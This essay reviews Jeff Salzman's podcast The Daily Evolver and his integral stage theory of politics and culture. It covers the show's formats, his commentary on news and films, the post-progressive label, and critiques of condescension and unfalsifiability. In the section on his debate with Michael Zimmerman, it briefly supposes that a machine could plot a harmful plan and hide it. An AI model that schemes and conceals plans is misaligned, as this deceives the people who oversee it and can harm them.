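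At one point the three hosts argued in front of the participants about how to approach the state of the world. Some participants cheered for one side or another, and one almost asked them to stop. The hosts wanted to show that a group can use conflict instead of smoothing it over, a habit they regarded as a weakness of Green. The argument tested their claim fairly well, because it made people uncomfortable and still gave them plenty to discuss afterwards.

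Wilber's talk was less persuasive. He urged those present to "own" being second tier, to which Aurami added "if we are" in brackets. He also said it was a scientific fact that they were the leading edge of evolution. Aurami recorded his estimate of people at Turquoise as "five per cent or 1 in 2000", two figures that differ a hundredfold. Either way, coming to Boulder for a weekend doesn't show what stage someone has reached. Susanne Cook-Greuter, known for her work on measuring the later stages of adult development, was in the room but had asked to be treated as an elder, not as a representative of her work. Wilber attributed reluctance to claim the label to leftover Green habits, which made it hard to doubt him politely.

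One participant had expected Wilber to explain what being integral meant, and found it "very frustrating" to hear that nobody knew. Aurami mainly criticized the hosts for planning little to carry the weekend's effects into the wider world. Participants partly made up for this by holding five follow-up conference calls, and the hosts planned another gathering for May 2014.

Salzman discussed the event in The Shrink & The Pundit's *Thank you for seeing me* with Keith Witt, a psychotherapist whose ideas had influenced its design. Salzman had wanted a structure tight enough to hold the group together but loose enough to change, and he thought the participants had handled it well. Both men wanted future events to do more to help people recognize their unusual gifts. They were especially inspired by the participants in their twenties, whom they considered the best evidence that the future is in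 good hands. However, young people who choose to spend a long weekend on higher consciousness are not typical of their generation.

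## What is The Daily Evolver, and how does it work?

The Daily Evolver is a podcast in which Salzman interprets a news story or a film through the stages of integral theory. He probably started it in 2011, about the time he and his partners handed over Boulder Integral. A podcast directory, Play Podcasts' *The Daily Evolver*, dates the first of its 390 episodes to that year. In January 2023 the podcaster Carter Phipps credited Salzman with "well over a decade" of this work, according to Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of jeff salzman*, which is consistent with a 2011 start. The directory covers only audio, so Salzman may have blogged under the name before he recorded anything.

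Despite its name, The Daily Evolver averaged about one episode every 11 days, with 390 episodes in 12 years. Even in 2018, its busiest year, it released only 62. A typical episode lasts 45 minutes, and the whole catalog would take roughly 280 hours to hear. No reliable count of its listeners seems to be public.

### Formats

By 2014 the show had two kinds of episode. Luojieli (2014) called them the "descending" and "ascending" currents in *Love and Evolution in the Revolving Door*, an enthusiastic listener's review. In the descending current, Salzman applied the theory to current events. In the ascending one, The Shrink & The Pundit, he talked with Keith Witt about new developments in the theory itself, though their talks were often about ordinary troubles such as divorce, infidelity and the midlife crisis. A reviewer on Apple Podcasts said a friend called the pair "the Click and Clack of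 psychology", after the two brothers who joked about car repairs on American public radio.

Salzman added other formats over the years. The dates below come from show notes on Play Podcasts, Ivy.fm and TuneIn, and some formats may have started earlier or lasted longer.

| Format | Known dates | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Shrink & The Pundit | By 2014, until at least June 2023 | Conversations with Witt |
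| Live show | By late 2015; twice a week on Integral Life by November 2018 | Live commentary and guests |
| Post-Progressive Inquiries | 2021 | Interviews, with Steve McIntosh as co-host |
| This Week in The New York Times | 2021 | YouTube commentary on the newspaper's stories and columns |
| The Daily Evolver Live | 2023 | Thursday conversations on YouTube with Ankur Delight, a coach and podcaster |
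| Fireside Chats | 2023 and 2024 | Talks and questions with Integral Life's practice community |

In 2023 Salzman held the Fireside Chats on the first and third Wednesdays of the month and posted free links to them. Integral Life's *Fireside Chat on Politics and Culture, with Jeff Salzman* advertised a session on February 7, probably in 2024, that was open only to supporting members. It lasted 75 minutes and combined his commentary with participants' questions. He could use the recording as a podcast episode, which saved work much as CareerTrack's tapes had.

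He also interviewed guests including a Buddhist nun, a tennis coach and a Jesuit priest who helped him consider whether Pope Francis was integral. Some interviews started from something that bothered Salzman. For example, he had always found jazz annoying, so he invited the critic Greg Thomas to stay with him and play and explain records, then made two episodes about it.

In 2021, Salzman interviewed Dan Lawton, a meditation teacher who had written about a breakdown he blamed on mindfulness practice. Salzman had a similar experience years earlier, when intense meditation set off a long period of anxiety. His teachers told him to keep meditating, and he began to recover only after he fled a retreat. In his notes on the interview, which Play Podcasts carries, he wrote that the ordeal "undoubtedly fueled" his later work on Integral Life Practice, and that he wished he'd had the practice ten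 years earlier. This helps explain why the Institute's kit included exercise and psychological work alongside meditation.

### Is the show still running?

The newest episode in the directories, dated January 9, 2024, discusses *Maestro*, Bradley Cooper's film about Leonard Bernstein. Salzman ended the episode notes by inviting listeners to a Fireside Chat on February 21, so he wasn't planning to stop that month. But in August 2023 he had talked about what drew him as he entered "semi-retirement".

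Play Podcasts classifies the show as on hiatus or wound down. Its episode list stops in November 2023 and omits the last two episodes, but the classification is probably right. Integral Life's *Practice Integral, Together*, a program of live sessions for September and October 2025, includes one session with Witt and none with Salzman. He may still be teaching elsewhere, and he doesn't appear to have announced an end to the podcast.

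### How Salzman reads a story

In a July 2021 episode, for example, Salzman sorted reactions to a Bill Maher routine by stage. Maher, a comedian, had mocked the cultural left for "progressophobia", an inability to see that life has improved. Modern commentators, such as Joe Scarborough on the center left and Peggy Noonan on the center right, applauded. Traditionalists see no progress in a wicked world and hope for redemption instead. Progressives, at the postmodern stage, take talk of progress as an insult to everyone who is still suffering. Salzman looked for an idea of progress that could hold up against all three reactions, and proposed an "ever-widening circle of moral consideration".

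This is a useful way to understand an argument. It explains why the same joke sounds like common sense to one person and cruelty to another, and it gives Salzman an alternative to picking a side. It's less reliable for classifying people. For example, Noonan, one of his two examples of the modern worldview, has written a book praising Pope John Paul II.

The method also works better on some subjects than others. It suits the 2023 film *Barbie* because the history of dolls fits three stages. Girls played at motherhood with baby dolls, then Barbie offered them fashion and careers, and then the film made fun of all of it. Salzman thought the film's postmodern treatment got its audience "not very far".

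The stage theory fits less well when he discusses the United Auto Workers' deal with the three big American carmakers that November. The union had won a 25 percent raise, equal pay for the same job and the right to strike over plant closings, and the episode's notes describe all three as a further move into Green. But workers at any stage might want a raise, and the same union was already striking against General Motors in the winter of 1936.

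### Israel and Palestine

Salzman released "Israel and Palestine: A Developmental View" on October 14, 2023, a week after the Hamas attack on Israel. The first half is a talk he gave to the Developmental Alliance, a monthly online group, and the second is a more personal conversation with Delight. He proposed that cultural development could get beyond the "dueling perspectives of history, politics, religion and race".

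His description of the episode doesn't assign a stage to either side. The title of an excerpt that Delight had put out two days earlier, "Four Reactions To Horrific Violence inside each one of us", is a clue to how he used the stages. The excerpt also came from a talk to the Developmental Alliance, almost certainly the same one. If the four reactions follow the stages from Red to Green, they would be something like a wish for revenge, loyalty to one's own people, a search for a workable settlement, and grief for the victims on both sides. If so, Salzman was asking listeners to find all four in themselves before judging anyone else, which is a much better use of the stages than labeling two peoples.

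Two weeks later, he and Delight asked what would really help. They discussed meditation, the evolution of empathy and a "Kosmo-centric" view, which Salzman placed beyond Green's "world-centric" one. In Wilber's vocabulary, a world-centric person cares about all human beings, while a Kosmo-centric person feels at one with everything that exists.

After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, Salzman described a clash between modern, secular societies and premodern ones, but he also blamed the West for a history of harm from the Crusades to the Iraq war. He suggested that people imagine themselves as a hawk, a dove, a refugee and a terrorist in turn. He thought ISIS appealed to young Muslims in Europe because they lived as second-class citizens in countries with no place for their God, and because it offered them a romantic call to fight.

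This is a plausible account of why a movement attracts recruits, and it suggests a response. The Israeli-Palestinian conflict is harder to treat this way because it is also about land, borders and security, which people at any stage can fight over. Stages might help explain why one Israeli or Palestinian wants revenge and another wants a truce, but they don't show where a border should go. In Wilber's own quadrants, that question would fall under "Its", while Salzman's commentary is usually strongest on "We".

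### The argument with Michael Zimmerman about machines

Michael Zimmerman is a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder and co-author of a book on integral ecology. He discussed the Singularity, the idea that technology will soon transform humanity beyond recognition, in Expanding Mind's *Transhuman Yearnings* (2014). His undated conversation with Salzman about artificial intelligence probably comes from around 2018. Integral Life published it with an ad for live episodes every Tuesday and Thursday, and in November 2018 Salzman mentioned that the site was hosting him twice a week.

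Salzman conceded that machines might become extremely capable with information, observe themselves, learn, and even pass as human. But he doubted that they would ever "hope and dream" or "plot and scheme", because he believes no system of material parts, however complex, can create "a shred of interiority". Zimmerman was "not so sure", and offered a couple of scenarios that scared Salzman.

Salzman had already granted that machines behave impressively, so better machines can't refute his argument, which rests on metaphysics. In his 2015 conversation with Frank Visser, he defended the view that consciousness, or Spirit, is the basis of everything that exists. If so, consciousness doesn't arise from having enough matter, and adding more circuits won't make a machine conscious.

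But a brain is also a system of material parts. Salzman could reply that the brain doesn't create interiority either and only gives it a form. He would then have to explain why neurons can do this and silicon can't. If consciousness is the basis of everything, that includes computers, so his view leaves more room for a conscious machine than he allowed. Zimmerman's doubt seems the safer position.

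Salzman also groups hoping and dreaming, which may well require inner experience, with plotting and scheming, which might not. A machine could form a harmful plan and hide it without feeling anything. So even if Salzman's argument is correct, it gives little reason to dismiss Elon Musk's warnings about killer robots, which the episode's introduction mentions.

He returned to the subject with Delight in June 2023, in an episode about strikes and the changing workplace. They asked whether artificial intelligence would be able to create.

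### What "post-progressive" means

Salzman and Phipps sit on the board of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, which McIntosh founded. The institute sponsors the Developmental Alliance and, according to McIntosh, coproduced Post-Progressive Inquiries with The Daily Evolver. When Delight asked Salzman for an integral approach to abortion in February 2023, he presented a solution from McIntosh and the institute.

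In June 2021 McIntosh came on the show to introduce the institute's new web publication, The Post-Progressive Post, subtitled "A Home for the Politically Homeless". Its writers look for "win-win-win" positions that honor traditional, modern and postmodern values together. The Daily Evolver also adopted the "post-progressive" label. Ubook lists the show with what is probably an older tagline, "Integral insight into politics and culture", while other directories use "A Post-Progressive Look at Politics and Culture".

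"Post-progressive" is therefore roughly a political name for "integral", the stage after the progressives' Green. The label doesn't mean "anti-progressive". Salzman has often defended Green, and in a 2018 episode he praised postmodern values for inspiring the civil rights, feminist and environmental movements. The label doesn't mean "moderate" either, and McIntosh has written an article called "Why Centrism Fails".

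Salzman saw a good example of the approach in an essay by Holly Muir and Spencer Greenberg on the split between social justice advocates and left-leaning critics of "woke" politics. The essay presents both sides' views on 13 topics in good faith. Salzman admired Muir and Greenberg for this and explained that integral thinking is less about reconciling opposed worldviews than accommodating them. They seem to have treated both sides fairly without ranking them, though, which suggests that such fairness doesn't depend on the stages.

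The "post-progressive" label may also put off conservatives, who are half of its intended audience, because it implies that progressives are one step from the goal and traditionalists are three. McIntosh's own politics were also easy to guess, since he greeted the start of Joe Biden's presidency as the end of "an ugly chapter in American history".

### Is it condescending?

Salzman has raised this objection himself. After the San Bernardino shooting in December 2015, he argued that modern countries should guide premodern ones, much as a parent guides a child, into modernity, where violence drops sharply. He admitted that the comparison "feels like it's condescending" and set off his "green alarms", but said that from an integral perspective "it's literally true."

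That isn't much of a reply, because the integral perspective is what's in dispute. The comparison is also weak because a good parent acts for the child's sake, whereas Western governments had a long record of harming the societies they would now be raising, as Salzman himself had said a few weeks earlier in his episode on Paris.

The objection became a public quarrel in August 2021, when the author Nora Bateson tweeted that stage theory was "BS" and "colonial as hell". Freinacht replied in *Hanzi Freinacht on the Validity of Stage Theories* that she was deriving an "is" from an "ought". If people do develop in stages, the idea's unpleasant associations don't make it false. He is right about the logic, but he has defended only the claim that stages exist. A commentator who assigns stages to voters and countries from a distance needs separate evidence that he has assigned them correctly.

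Salzman devoted an episode to the quarrel that October and treated it as a contribution to "the evolution of evolutionary thought". A month later, listeners asked him about *The Dawn of Everything*, in which David Graeber and David Wengrow attack the idea that societies evolve through a fixed sequence. He told his audience that he had not yet read the 706-page book and was responding to a video of the two men.

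Salzman answers the charge of condescension better when he applies the stages to himself. In March 2023 he advised Delight to integrate the strengths of every stage, including the anger and raw energy of Red. That August he said two David Brooks columns criticizing educated elites had helped him see that he and his "cool friends" had taken apart traditional values "with little regard to the price paid by the people who hold them".

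Judging by their comments, *New York Times* readers liked the columns much less than he did. The admission shows that the theory can make a person more self-critical, but it doesn't change the order of the stages. An essay on Integral World warns that such a ranking can justify treating people unequally.

Salzman's interviews haven't tested him very hard on this. Phipps is a colleague who says integral philosophy has deeply influenced him. Tripp Lanier, who hosts The New Man Podcast, credits Wilber's theory with "a huge impact on my life". Lanier invited his listeners to find common ground with "your bigot uncle" over the holidays, which is friendly but labels the uncle before the conversation starts. Terry Patten argued more with Salzman in New Republic of the Heart's *Befriending the State of the World* (2020), where they debated what a "general amnesty" between people with different worldviews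 would require. But Patten was an old friend and fellow integralist, so they argued from within the same theory.

### Could events prove it wrong?

Phipps praised Salzman's "unwavering confidence that culture is indeed evolving, despite what the headlines might suggest," but a skeptic would criticize him for that same confidence.

In November 2023 Salzman responded to an essay in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that the past ten years of American life had been "uniquely stupid". Salzman said that a new stage always looks like a decline to people at the stage before it, as when a sweet 12-year-old turns into a sour 13-year-old. That may sometimes be true, but if growth looks like decline, bad news can't count as evidence against the theory. Parents can tell a difficult year from serious trouble because so many teenagers have grown up before, but there is no comparable record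 of societies passing from modern to postmodern to integral.

According to the notes to the December 2015 episode, traditionalists would follow Donald Trump to "abject defeat", which would turn more of them into modernists, because "defeated people usually grow". In October 2016 Salzman called the campaign a powerful engine of cultural evolution. On election night he met Patten and Diane Hamilton in Boulder to celebrate the victory they expected for Hillary Clinton, and the next day the three recorded an episode about facing reality. Salzman kept his theory after the forecast failed. By May 2018 he was asking on a German podcast whether authoritarian movements might also be doing "the work of progressive emergence".

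Salzman accepts that societies can go backward. He said in 2015 that the Iraq war had put the Muslim world into "arrested development and even in a functional regression". He also supports his optimism with the long decline in violent deaths, a claim anyone can check. His case would be stronger if he used checkable claims more often and specified in advance what would count as a setback.

Visser had made a related point in their 2015 conversation. He said that a person who believes Spirit is behind everything can feel safe, because it will all work out in the end. Without that belief, he said, progress is still possible, but people can also do great damage, for example by using up the world's resources. Salzman replied that Visser was leaving out the inner side of reality, and that seeing Spirit at work takes spiritual insight, which usually comes from practice. That may be so, but it means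 a listener would have to learn to meditate before being able to tell whether the country is progressing or declining.
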